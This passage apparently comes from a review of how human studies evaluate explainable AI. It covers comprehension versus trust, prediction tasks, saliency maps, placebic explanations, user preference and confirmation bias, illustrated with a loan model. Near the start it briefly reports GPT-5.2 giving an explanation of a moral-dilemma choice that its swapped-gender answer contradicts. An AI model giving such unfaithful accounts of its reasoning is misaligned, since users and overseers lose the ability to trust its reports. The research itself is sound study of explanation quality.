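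Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women. Its explanation was that the numbers on each side were equal, so it followed a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, its answer was to swerve into the men.

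These models are no longer the newest, and the test used other language models as predictors instead of people. The test also covers only claims about how answers depend on inputs. A statement about training data or internal concepts could be false and still help a predictor. But a lender can check claims about inputs the same way it would check a counterfactual, by running the model on similar applications.

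## What human studies measure

Mayne and colleagues used language models as the predictors when they tested whether explanations help anyone predict a model. People seem more natural judges, because Doshi-Velez and Kim, like Miller, define interpretability by what a person can understand. The direct way to find that out is to give a person the explanation and see what they can do with it. Two explanations can be equally faithful to a lender's model, and no calculation on the model alone will show which one a loan officer can use.

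Jacovi and Goldberg's warning still applies when people say that an explanation seems right, because they are reporting its plausibility. But a study can also ask people to use the explanation, for example to predict the model's next output. Their predictions can then be checked against the actual output, and a convincing but wrong explanation should lower their scores.

### Three levels of evaluation

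Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how close they come to real use:

- In an application-grounded evaluation, the people who will use the explanation do their real task, or part of it. Loan officers might decide on old applications whose outcomes the lender already knows. Explanations written by people provide a baseline.
- In a human-grounded evaluation, ordinary people do a simpler task that keeps the essentials of the real one. This costs less and allows larger samples.
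- A functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. A formal property, such as the depth of a decision tree, stands in for how well people would understand the model.

The cheaper levels of evaluation depend on the more expensive ones. Using a decision tree's depth to measure interpretability makes sense only if studies have shown that people understand shallow trees better, and a simplified task is informative only if its results hold for the real one. Doshi-Velez and Kim left open which measures and simplified tasks suit which applications.

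### What counts as success

Human studies also differ in what they ask participants to do. The loan formula s = I − 2M − 1 can illustrate the main outcomes:

| Outcome | What the participant does | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predicts the model's decision on a new applicant with an income of £50,000 and one missed payment | Approval, since 5 − 2 − 1 = 2 |
| Counterfactual simulation | Learns that the model refused someone with £40,000 and two missed payments, and predicts its decision with only one | Approval, since 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 |
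| Error detection | Reviews an approval that the model gave because a clerk typed £400,000 instead of £40,000 | Overruling the model |
| Decision quality | Decides whether to lend, with the model's advice | Whatever the borrower goes on to do |
| Trust and satisfaction | Rates the model or the explanation in a questionnaire | None |

Someone who has memorised the model's formula will predict every output, including the approval of the applicant whose income was mistyped, but may never notice the typing error. Trust differs from both predicting outputs and noticing errors, because a high trust rating is desirable only if the model is trustworthy.

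### Better comprehension, lower trust

In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) compared five popular tools for visualizing explanations. Three of them (SHAP, LIME and ELI5) display attributions. Anchors gives an if-then rule under which the model's output almost never changes, and a ceteris-paribus profile plots how the output changes as one input varies. The loan model they used, trained on census data, gave loans to 24% of men and 1.4% of women in one test set. They divided 438 people, mostly without expertise in machine learning, among six charts and showed every group the same seven cases.

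| Chart | Comprehension score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP, waterfall version | 39.7 | 52.0 |
| SHAP, force version | 38.7 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profile | 23.9 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 53.9 |

People trusted the model most with the two charts they understood least. Across participants, comprehension and trust had a correlation of −0.28, apparently because people who understood the model noticed its bias. Each extra point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Through perceived bias, then, an extra point of comprehension was associated with about 0.63 fewer points of trust. Comprehension had no significant link with trust once the analysis controlled for perceived bias.

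Follow-up experiments supported this account. Adding exact values to the ceteris-paribus chart raised comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations and lowered trust by 0.26. Using a fairer model raised trust by 0.44. But redesigning a chart to make the bias less noticeable, without changing the model, also raised trust by 0.20. A developer who measured success by trust could therefore succeed by hiding the model's bias.

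The comprehension scores also need careful interpretation, because the questions were about attribution. They asked which input mattered most and which inputs pushed towards approval, and LIME, SHAP and ELI5 display those answers. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that ceteris-paribus profiles were not designed to show an input's importance, so a test about the effects of changing an input might have produced a different ranking.

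Asking people how well they understand a model does not solve this, because perceived and measured comprehension correlated at only 0.33. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model raised perceived understanding and perceived trust together. This is compatible with the fall in trust that Kaufman and colleagues found, since feeling that one understands a model is different from passing a test on it.

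### Predicting what a model will do

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) aimed to isolate the effect of explanations on prediction. Thirty-two undergraduates made 2,166 predictions about small neural networks that classified film reviews or estimated whether people earned more than $50,000. The study tested five kinds of explanation: LIME, Anchors, a series of edits that eventually flips the output, a similar known case (a "prototype"), and a combination of all four.

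In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. The explained examples had to be separate from the test inputs because a LIME explanation includes the model's predicted output. The researchers also balanced the cases the model got right with those it got wrong, so that nobody could do well by giving the true answer each time.

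LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71%. Prototypes raised accuracy by 9.5 points on the counterfactual test, in which participants predicted the model's output on an edited input. No other method had a clear effect, and the combination barely raised accuracy on the income data. Both improvements are uncertain, because their p-values were 0.014 and 0.032 in a set of 20 overlapping comparisons, where about one might look significant by chance.

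Some explanations don't help people once the input changes. In one example, the model had rated "a bittersweet film" as positive, and the Anchors explanation was the word "bittersweet". The edited review replaced that word with "teary". The Anchors rule applied only to text containing "bittersweet", so it didn't help participants with the new sentence.

These networks were small even in 2020, and the figures are now mostly of historical interest. The precautions in the design have aged better.

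### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

A model may still mislead people who can predict its output. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some participants saw a formula with two inputs and others saw one with eight, while two more groups used the same models without seeing the formulas. Every group saw the same facts about each apartment, and the models' predictions were the same in nearly every case. Linear models are still in use, but results for them may not apply to large networks.

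As expected, people who saw the two-input formula were best at predicting the model's estimates. But on ordinary apartments they followed those estimates no more closely than people who had the eight-input black box, even though participants would have done better, on average, to accept them.

The most surprising result came from an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the estimate less than people who could not. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result.

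A third experiment asked participants for their own estimate before they saw the model. It measured how far they moved towards the model's advice:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the first estimate, m is the model's prediction and u₂ is the final estimate. Someone who moves from $800,000 to $1,000,000 after the model predicts $1,200,000 gives the prediction a weight of $200,000/$400,000 = 0.5. The weights for the two-input formula and the eight-input black box were about the same. People who saw a formula were better at correcting the model's mistakes in this experiment than in the earlier ones. In the fourth experiment, a note that the apartment was unusual almost removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula.

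Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula gave people too much to look at. If so, the original finding is partly due to the order and layout of information on the screen, and a lender could perhaps avoid the harm by having officers record their own view first.

### When a practice task replaces a decision

People who are asked to predict a model's output have to pay attention to it, whereas a busy loan officer can ignore the explanation. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether this difference matters. Participants saw photographs of 24 meals. In one study, 183 people predicted whether an AI would judge that each meal exceeded a given fat content. In the other, 102 people made that judgment themselves, and 65 of them had both the AI's advice and explanations. The explanations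 were either four similar meals or a list of recognised ingredients. The AI was simulated and was right 75% of the time, so the age of the technology hardly affects the result.

When people predicted the AI's answer, 62% preferred explanations that showed similar meals over ones that listed ingredients, and accuracy was 64% with either. When people made the decision themselves, 63% preferred the list of ingredients. But when the AI was wrong, they reached the right answer 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% of the time with ingredients, a difference that the prediction task had not revealed.

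Explanations helped overall. Accuracy was 46% without the AI, 68% with its advice alone and 74% with advice and explanations. But someone who accepted all the advice would have scored 75%.

A smaller study of 11 people shows that the method can alter the result. Participants did the same decision task but talked through their reasoning, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. Buçinca and colleagues think talking made participants engage with explanations they would otherwise have skimmed.

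### Four explanations of a loan decision

Few studies put different kinds of explanation side by side on one task. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, did so with loans. They divided 288 people among six conditions. One group had no AI, and another saw a model's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. The other four groups saw all of that plus one kind of explanation:

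- the three most similar past applications
- a bar chart of SHAP attributions
- an Anchors rule
- three counterfactuals.

Participants practised on eight applications with feedback and then decided on eight more, with a small bonus for each correct answer. The model was 83% accurate overall, but Cau and Spano chose cases on which it was right only five times out of eight, to see whether people would follow it when it was wrong.

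The researchers had predicted that attributions would give the best accuracy, and they required a p-value below 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses. No explanation met that threshold. Counterfactuals came closest at 0.0149, followed by attributions at 0.0349. They also found no reliable differences among the groups that had the AI.

The paper's abstract nevertheless states that counterfactuals improved accuracy, based on a later, exploratory analysis that separated the AI's correct and incorrect predictions. The coefficient for counterfactuals was 0.87, with a further −0.84 when the AI was right. In this kind of statistical model, 0.87 is normally the effect when the AI was wrong, and 0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03 is the effect when it was right. Counterfactuals may therefore have helped people reject bad advice without making them less likely to accept good advice. That would be useful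 to a lender, but it needs a new study designed to test it. Participants also found counterfactuals harder to understand than attributions.

The AI's stated confidence made a much clearer difference. High confidence raised the odds that people would follow the model about 3.4-fold. On one application where the model was confident and wrong, only 14.6% of participants made the right decision. Participants averaged about 52% accuracy across the eight applications, lower than the model's 62.5%. Because they did this badly on an unfamiliar task, a modest benefit from any explanation would have been hard to detect.

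The participants also played loan officers, so the study does not show which explanation would best help a refused applicant qualify next year, which is the main purpose of counterfactuals. It does not test influence either, because the similar applications were the nearest ones in the data.

### Saliency maps that gave away the answer

If an explanation fails to help, the explanation may be bad or people may be unable to use it. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) separated these possibilities in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*. They tested two real saliency methods, SmoothGrad (an averaged gradient) and Grad-CAM, alongside artificial "oracle" maps designed to point to the right answer.

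Their 42 participants all had some experience of machine learning. In one task, they chose which of two image classifiers was more likely to be right about whether a picture contained a bus or train. The researchers had trained one classifier on pictures of cars, vans and trucks mislabelled as buses and trains. In the other task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a classifier's output. Some saw maps only on the 32 training examples, and others saw them during the test as well.

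For the choice between classifiers, the oracle followed simple rules. If a classifier detected a bus or train, its map highlighted a vehicle, or a rectangle if there was no vehicle. Otherwise the map highlighted some other object. If both classifiers gave the same answer, the more confident one had the brighter map. The difference between the two maps therefore always revealed the correct choice.

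| Maps | Choosing the better classifier | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, training only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, training and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, training only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, training and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, training only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, training and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the group without maps was statistically significant. The closest to significance was a drop to 48.9% among people who had SmoothGrad maps throughout. With about six people in each group, the margins of error were around ten percentage points. The study could easily have missed a useful gain, so it is weak evidence that saliency maps do not help.

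The oracle result is more informative, because people who were shown the answer during the test still chose the wrong classifier about a quarter of the time. Participants also interpreted the oracle maps in very different ways. One person, who had seen them only during training, wrote that a classifier looked for "long horizontal smears". People could misinterpret a real saliency map in the same way, even if it were perfectly faithful.

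Judging by participants' descriptions of the classifiers, the maps seem to have drawn attention to some patterns and away from others. Five of the 12 people with oracle maps mentioned that one classifier mistook cars for buses or trains, compared with one of the six who had no maps. On the blur task, five of the six people without maps noticed that blurring never changed a negative answer, but only three of the 24 with real saliency maps did.

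### Putting people inside the search for a model

The studies so far compare explanations or models that someone had already chosen. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, used people's performance to choose the model itself, which is the most direct use of human studies for selection. They looked for the model M that maximises

p(X | M) × p(M)

where p(X | M) is high if the model is accurate on the data X, and p(M) is high if people find the model easy to use. Other researchers had filled in p(M) with a formal property such as the number of inputs. Lage and colleagues measured it by timing people as they worked out the model's output. The score for a model on one input is

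maximum time allowed − average time taken

and p(M) is proportional to the average score over a sample of inputs. If the limit is 60 seconds, a decision tree that takes people 20 seconds scores 40, and one that takes 35 seconds scores 25.

Testing hundreds of trees on people would cost too much. The computer therefore first trained 500 trees and kept those above an accuracy threshold. After people had tried one tree, a statistical model estimated the times for similar trees and how uncertain each estimate was. The next tree to test was the one with the lowest value of

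estimated time − uncertainty

Suppose one untested tree has an estimate of 22 seconds with an uncertainty of 3, and another has an estimate of 25 seconds with an uncertainty of 10. Subtracting the uncertainty from each estimate gives 19 and 15, so people try the second tree, which might turn out to be much faster.

Lage and colleagues ran ten rounds of this search with machine-learning researchers as participants, and response times fell. The search selected a tree with few questions and short paths for data about mushrooms, and a tree that used few inputs for census data. A designer who had decided in advance that "interpretable" meant "few inputs" would have chosen well for the census data but perhaps badly for the mushroom data.

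The method depends on choosing the right thing to measure. Faster answers score better, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people were no better at catching errors with the model they could predict best. Lage and colleagues allow for other measures, so a lender could replace the timing task with one where officers look for mistakes.

### What carries over

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a recent survey that found user studies often produce conflicting results on trust, usability, understanding and task performance. Some of this conflict is unsurprising because the results depend so much on the details of each study. LIME helped Hase and Bansal's students with tables but not with film reviews. In one column of Im and colleagues' results, SmoothGrad had both the highest and the lowest score, depending on when people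 saw the maps.

Differences between users are harder to establish. Lage and colleagues first tried their timing task on crowdworkers, whose results varied so much that the search was not worth the cost. Earlier studies of music and nutrition had found differences between people who enjoy demanding thought and people who don't, so Cau and Spano compared the two groups. They found no difference in accuracy or reported effort, and suggest that the trait may matter less when a task is complicated.

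Pooling studies does not remove these problems. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, selected 90 studies from 1,305. Sixty of them measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and the explanations ranged from interactive dashboards to written narratives. An average over such a mixture may show whether explanations and trust are generally correlated, but a lender can't use it to choose an explanation or to judge whether the extra trust is justified. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports that incorrect explanations raised trust in some studies, while nonsensical or inaccurate ones lowered it in others. It also notes that joint accuracy is an imperfect measure of understanding, since a wrong explanation might harm decisions only by changing how much people rely on the AI.

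Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and people's measured performance in the cells. If enough cells were filled, researchers could look for hidden similarities between tasks and predict which methods would suit a new one, the way a film service predicts what a viewer will like. Cau and Spano's experiment would fill part of one row, and every further cell needs its own study.

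A lender that cannot wait for the table could run a small test with its own loan officers. Simulations by Lage and colleagues give this some support. Ranking models by the right measure on a small sample of cases often came closer to the true order than ranking them by the wrong measure on far more data.

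## What users prefer and what helps them

Testing explanations on loan officers takes time, so a lender might instead let people choose their own. Its software could offer an attribution, a list of similar borrowers and a counterfactual, and from then on show whichever kind each person picks.

There is a good case for letting users choose which explanation they get. An applicant who was refused a loan knows whether they want to contest the decision or qualify next year, while the lender has to guess. Human studies usually report averages, so the explanation that does best in a study may still suit some people badly. People may also want more control than they usually get. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites a study in which non-experts were unhappy with fixed explanations and would rather have asked questions in ordinary language.

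The proposal works only if people can tell which explanations help them, but they judge only some qualities of an explanation well.

### What a preference is good evidence of

In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 698 people in the United States. Each participant read about one AI decision, such as a loan refusal, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation, and ranked six explanations of it. One explanation listed all the causes, another was a counterfactual, and the rest compared the person with their own past or with other people.

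The complete list ranked highest overall, but for the loan refusal people preferred the counterfactual and a comparison with someone who got the loan. The most common words in their written reasons were "easy" (126 times), "clear" (66) and "relevant" (38). They found it easier to pick out the important information in the shorter explanations, but said the complete list helped them most in understanding the decision.

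*From Facts to Foils* (2025), a study of smart homes, found no strong overall preference between counterfactuals and explanations that state a cause. People who liked short, practical explanations chose counterfactuals, especially when these suggested something they could do. Under time pressure, people leaned towards explanations that state a cause.

Answers like these are good evidence of how readable an explanation is, how much effort it takes and whether it seems relevant to the person's question. They can also reveal reactions that a test of accuracy would miss. For example, some of Ahn and colleagues' participants disliked being compared with other people at all. But the survey only shows which explanations people prefer when all of them are assumed to be accurate. It did not test whether anyone understood the decisions better.

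*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) asks separately whether people prefer an explanation and whether it is effective. It cites a study of self-driving cars in which explanations of why the car did one thing instead of another gave people no better understanding than ordinary "why" explanations. They did make people better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss. Whether an explanation helps can therefore depend on what people need it for.

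### Explanations that contain no useful information

A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but gives no useful information. The idea comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found in 1978 that people would accept an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience. If people are as satisfied with placebic explanations as with real ones, their satisfaction is weak evidence of what an explanation contains.

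Two papers from late 2025 tested this in separate experiments. The participants came from different websites and did different tasks, and one paper describes the other as earlier work. But the results are not independent, because the same team used nearly the same design both times, with the same three groups and similar questionnaires.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught two chess tactics to paid online workers. In up to ten practice puzzles, an AI assistant recommended a move whenever someone made a mistake. One group got no explanation of the move. The second got placebic text, such as "This move is the most advantageous." The third got "actionable" explanations, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then tried up to five puzzles without help. The score for a puzzle was

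1 / √(moves × seconds)

so someone who took two moves and 32 seconds scored 1/√64 = 0.125.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people, in three groups of 63, when imaginary Americans should start claiming their Social Security pensions to collect the most money. Participants practised on ten cases and then did ten more without help, for a bonus that shrank with each year of error. A typical placebic explanation was that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits. The actionable version was that the person had a long lifespan and should file later to increase their monthly payments.

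| Test result | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: average score (higher is better) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Pensions: average error in years (lower is better) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

In both experiments, the actionable group did significantly better than the placebic group. Its advantage over the group with no explanations was not significant in chess. In the pension task, that advantage was significant for the bonus (p = 0.036) but not for the average error (p = 0.073). The chess analysis used only 208 of 371 test attempts, from 70 people, because the researchers left out attempts that were unfinished, very slow or full of mistakes.

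Satisfaction with the assistant did not differ significantly between people given placebic explanations and people given actionable ones in either experiment. A further test in the pension study indicated that the two groups' average ratings were within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale. Shymanski and colleagues had also predicted that placebic explanations would satisfy people more than no explanation, but neither experiment found this.

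Another rating in the pension study did track performance. People who made smaller errors tended to say that the practice had prepared them better, with a correlation of −0.39 between rating and error. But they gave this rating after seeing their errors and bonuses, so they may have been rating their results rather than the practice.

Nobody in either experiment saw both kinds of explanation. A chess player who read the two sentences about the pawn side by side would probably choose the one that mentions the fork. The results are therefore stronger evidence against judging explanations by their satisfaction scores than against letting people choose from several.

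### When people have tried the alternatives

People can make poor choices even when they know the alternatives. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) notes that users can prefer and trust a decision aid that makes them perform worse. In Buçinca and colleagues' food study, most people preferred lists of ingredients, although examples of similar meals protected them better from the AI's mistakes.

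In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) had 30 people try three formats of explanation while directing a simulated self-driving car through a city. At each junction, an AI suggested a turn and explained it with a sentence, a feature-importance map (a picture of the road with the relevant parts highlighted) or a decision tree. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong. The explanations for these mentioned an irrelevant factor, such as the weather, and participants had learned to look out for such factors.

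People liked the sentences best, and they accepted less wrong advice with sentences than with maps. A developer who asked the group which format it preferred would have chosen a good one. But people who favoured the maps did not perform best with them, so asking each person would not have worked as well. The groups with different favourites must have been small, so the study could have missed a modest link between preference and performance. The task may also have suited sentences, because the word "weather" is easy to spot in one.

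The decision trees were the least popular format and the slowest to read. Yet people made fewer consecutive mistakes with them, perhaps because a tree made it easier to see what had gone wrong. Someone choosing a format after a few minutes' use would probably not notice that benefit.

In a second study, with 60 people, software chose the format at each junction. It kept two sets of probabilities for each driver, one based on their yes-or-no feedback about the formats and the other on their mistakes. One version combined them:

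chance of showing a format = λ × (preference probability) + (1 − λ) × (performance probability)

The software set λ by predicting the driver's next turn. Suppose the probability of showing a map is 0.7 based on a driver's feedback and 0.2 based on their mistakes. If the software is 80% sure that the driver will turn the right way, λ is 0.8 and the chance of a map is (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.60. If it is 80% sure that the driver will make a particular wrong turn, λ is 0.2 and the chance falls to 0.30. The software therefore gives more weight to what the driver likes when a mistake is unlikely, and to what has worked for them when a mistake is likely.

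People accepted wrong advice less often and took fewer unnecessary steps with the combined version than with one that followed preferences alone, although the preference-only version got more positive feedback during the drive. Silva and colleagues found no significant difference between the combined version and giving everyone explanations in sentences. Personalisation of this kind may therefore be most useful for a new task, where nobody yet knows which format works best.

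### Confident and wrong

If people knew which explanations had helped them, they could drop the rest. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can tell in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. The study used reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns to collect rewards. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. One hundred people saw explanations of an agent's behaviour, picked its goal from the four, which they would get right 25% of the time by guessing, and said how confident they were.

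| Explanation | Correct answers | Answers given with confidence | Correct when confident | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

The video helped people most and also got the highest rating, so ratings alone would have identified the best explanation, but not the second best. People thought they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but their accuracy with it was close to chance. When they used it and said they were "very confident", they were right only 21% of the time. The reward forecast got the lowest rating but the second-highest accuracy, mostly because it helped people spot the agent that was trying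 to lose a life.

The description and the saliency map concern only the agent's next action, so unsurprisingly they revealed little about its long-term goal. Many participants apparently did not notice this. That weakens part of the case for user choice, because people may know what question they have and still misjudge whether an explanation answers it. Some participants said the survey or the explanations confused them, and each explanation had only four questions, so the exact percentages matter less than the gap between confidence and accuracy.

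### How data scientists choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

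The interviewees cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each pushed the output up or down, but they did not expect the raw numbers to match. Krishna and colleagues turned these three concerns into measures of agreement. Suppose one explanation of a loan refusal ranks missed payments first, income second and savings third, while another ranks income first, missed payments second and age third. The explanations share two of their top three inputs, so their feature agreement is 2/3. Neither shared input has the same rank in both, so their rank agreement is 0. If they agree on the direction in which missed payments pushed the score but disagree on the direction for income, their sign agreement is 1/3.

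The researchers then compared six methods on tables, news text and images. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset on defendants' risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for several defendants. For news text, rank agreement among the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which large regions mattered, but methods that score single pixels hardly agreed. Some conflict is inevitable because the methods measure different things.

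In a separate online study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. When they thought two explanations disagreed at least somewhat, they said which they would rely on. They answered "it depends" in 38% of these cases. In the rest, they clearly preferred some methods, choosing KernelSHAP (the study's version of SHAP) 66.7% of the time and gradient times input only 7.0%, presumably out of the pairs that included each method.

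Krishna and colleagues found three main reasons for these choices:

- The method had a better theory or a more recent paper (33%).
- The explanation matched the participant's intuition (32%).
- LIME and SHAP suit data in tables (23%).

A method's theory can be a good reason to choose it, if the theory concerns the question at hand. One participant doubted that a gradient describes anything beyond very small changes, which is a relevant limit. Another preferred integrated gradients to a rival because of its "paper and axioms". But Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that a method can satisfy attractive axioms without letting users predict how the output would respond to a change. A paper's date is even weaker evidence, and SHAP's common use on tabular data does not show that it is right about this network.

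The appeals to intuition are more worrying. One participant called the number of prior offences and the length of time in jail "important for determining" the outcome. It may be sensible to expect these factors to predict reoffending, but that is not evidence that the network used them. Another participant noticed that one explanation gave weight only to age and race, and thought this could be a sign of biased data. Anyone who rejected an explanation because it pointed to race might be discarding evidence that the network was biased.

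Members of the public reason similarly. In Ahn and colleagues' survey, 135 people judged explanations by whether they mentioned factors that seemed important or irrelevant. One wrote of the loan refusal that being unemployed was "the most critical problem" and that no other reason mattered. Someone who thought this about the lender's formula, s = I − 2M − 1, would choose a false explanation, because the formula does not include employment. Such choices may reflect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief.

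In fairness, Krishna and colleagues' participants could not run the network to check anything. The question may also have had no right answer, since two attributions can both be correct about different things. One participant who answered "it depends" gave a better reason than any of the three common ones, explaining that the choice depended on whether they wanted a comparison with a baseline or a description of the model's immediate local behaviour.

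The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of responses described arbitrary rules or no way of resolving disagreements. That is 12 of 14 people, because the question covered only those who had met the problem in their everyday work. Seven used personal rules, such as favouring methods with well-documented software, five did not know what to do, and the other two said they would measure how faithful each explanation was. Even if the 14 were a random sample of practitioners, the true share could plausibly be from 57% to 98%. The finding that experts often lack a good way to choose is believable, but the sample is too small to give a precise percentage.

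### Letting measured benefit guide the choice

Someone who favors letting users choose can accept all this and still object to giving everyone the same explanation. Software could choose for each person based on what has improved their decisions, without asking what they like. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022), in *Learning to Explain Selectively*, built such a system for Quizbowl, a trivia game in which the clues in each question go from obscure to easy. Players interrupt as soon as they think they know the answer, and lose points if they are wrong.

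An AI model suggested an answer as the clues appeared. The system could add any of several aids:

- the model's other leading guesses, with its confidence in each
- similar questions from the training data
- highlighted words in the question or in those similar questions
- advice on whether to answer now.

These could be combined in 20 ways. For each new question, the system predicted how well the player would do with each combination, based on the question, the model's confidence and the player's record. A correct answer counted for more the earlier it came, with 0.3 points halfway through a question and only 0.05 at the end.

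Like Lage and colleagues' search for a decision tree, the system gave some preference to combinations whose benefit was still uncertain, to avoid missing a better one.

Twenty expert players used the system in a tournament of 144 questions. Those with selected explanations did clearly better than those who saw everything, and better than the AI playing alone. Among 20 crowdworkers, who answered 60 questions each, selection was only slightly better than showing everything. Their shorter game may be part of the reason. With the experts, the system at first favoured the list of other guesses, and it took about 60 questions to settle on highlighted words as the most useful aid.

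The size of the benefit is uncertain because the experiment had so few players and used only one game. It does show that software can learn which explanations to show from players' results alone. But the system rewarded any explanation that helped players win, whether or not it described the model correctly. A misleading highlight that happened to suggest the right answer would have scored well, so a developer would still have to check separately that the explanations are faithful.

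The method also needs many decisions from the same person and quick, reliable knowledge of which ones were right. A lender could arrange this for its loan officers by having them practise on old applications whose outcomes it already knows. It could not do this for someone who applies only once. For that applicant, the lender could check several explanations for accuracy in advance and let the applicant choose which question to ask and how much detail to read.

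## Confirmation bias in judging explanations

Many of Krishna and colleagues' participants chose the attribution that matched their intuition. We can't tell from that choice alone whether they were making sensible use of what they knew or protecting what they already believed, because the difference is in how people treat evidence against their view.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that favour a belief one already holds. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, reviewed decades of experiments and emphasised that people do this without noticing, unlike a lawyer who deliberately gathers only the facts that help a client. People show the bias even towards hypotheses they have no personal stake in.

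Nickerson describes one experiment on how people seek evidence and another on how they interpret it. In the first, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. People who guessed "successive even numbers" usually tried more even numbers, such as 8, 10, 12, and were told each time that they fitted. They would have got the same answer if the rule had been "any three increasing numbers", so their tests could not have shown that their guess was wrong. In the second, two groups watched the same video of a child taking a school test. The group that believed she came from a richer background rated her performance above her grade level, and the group that believed she came from a poorer one rated it below.

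People judging an explanation may look only for cases that fit what they already believe, or read ambiguous evidence as support for it. A loan officer who thinks a model penalises missed payments might look only at refused applicants who had missed some, and never find out that the model refuses many people who had not. Two auditors with different theories about a model might look at the same heatmap and each see support for their own theory.

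### Prior knowledge, trust and agreeableness

Using prior knowledge is not a bias. Bayes' rule shows how much weight it should get:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true.

Suppose a user thinks that a model for predicting reoffending is four times as likely to rely on prior convictions as on race. The user then sees an explanation that points to race. After allowing for the method's mistakes, such an explanation is twice as likely if the model relies on race. The odds in favour of convictions become

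4/1 × 1/2 = 2/1

The user's probability for convictions has fallen from 80% to 67%, but convictions are still more likely than race. Someone who heard only the user's final opinion might think the user had ignored the explanation, even though the user gave it the right weight. Three independent pieces of evidence of this strength would make race twice as likely as convictions.

Bias begins when the user discounts evidence because it contradicts their belief. Suppose the user sees two equally strong explanations, one pointing to convictions and the other to race. The first should raise the odds in favor of convictions from 4:1 to 8:1, and the second should bring them back to 4:1. A user who accepts the first and dismisses the second as a glitch ends up at 8:1. If the user does this with ten such pairs, the odds reach 4,096:1, even though the evidence was evenly balanced.

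A less obvious mistake is to ask only how well the evidence fits the favoured hypothesis, which amounts to ignoring the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Nickerson reports that people often do this. For example, some saliency methods drew outlines of birds even for scrambled networks. Such outlines fit the theory that a classifier recognises birds by their shape, but they would be about as likely under any other theory. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the outlines should hardly change the odds that the theory is true.

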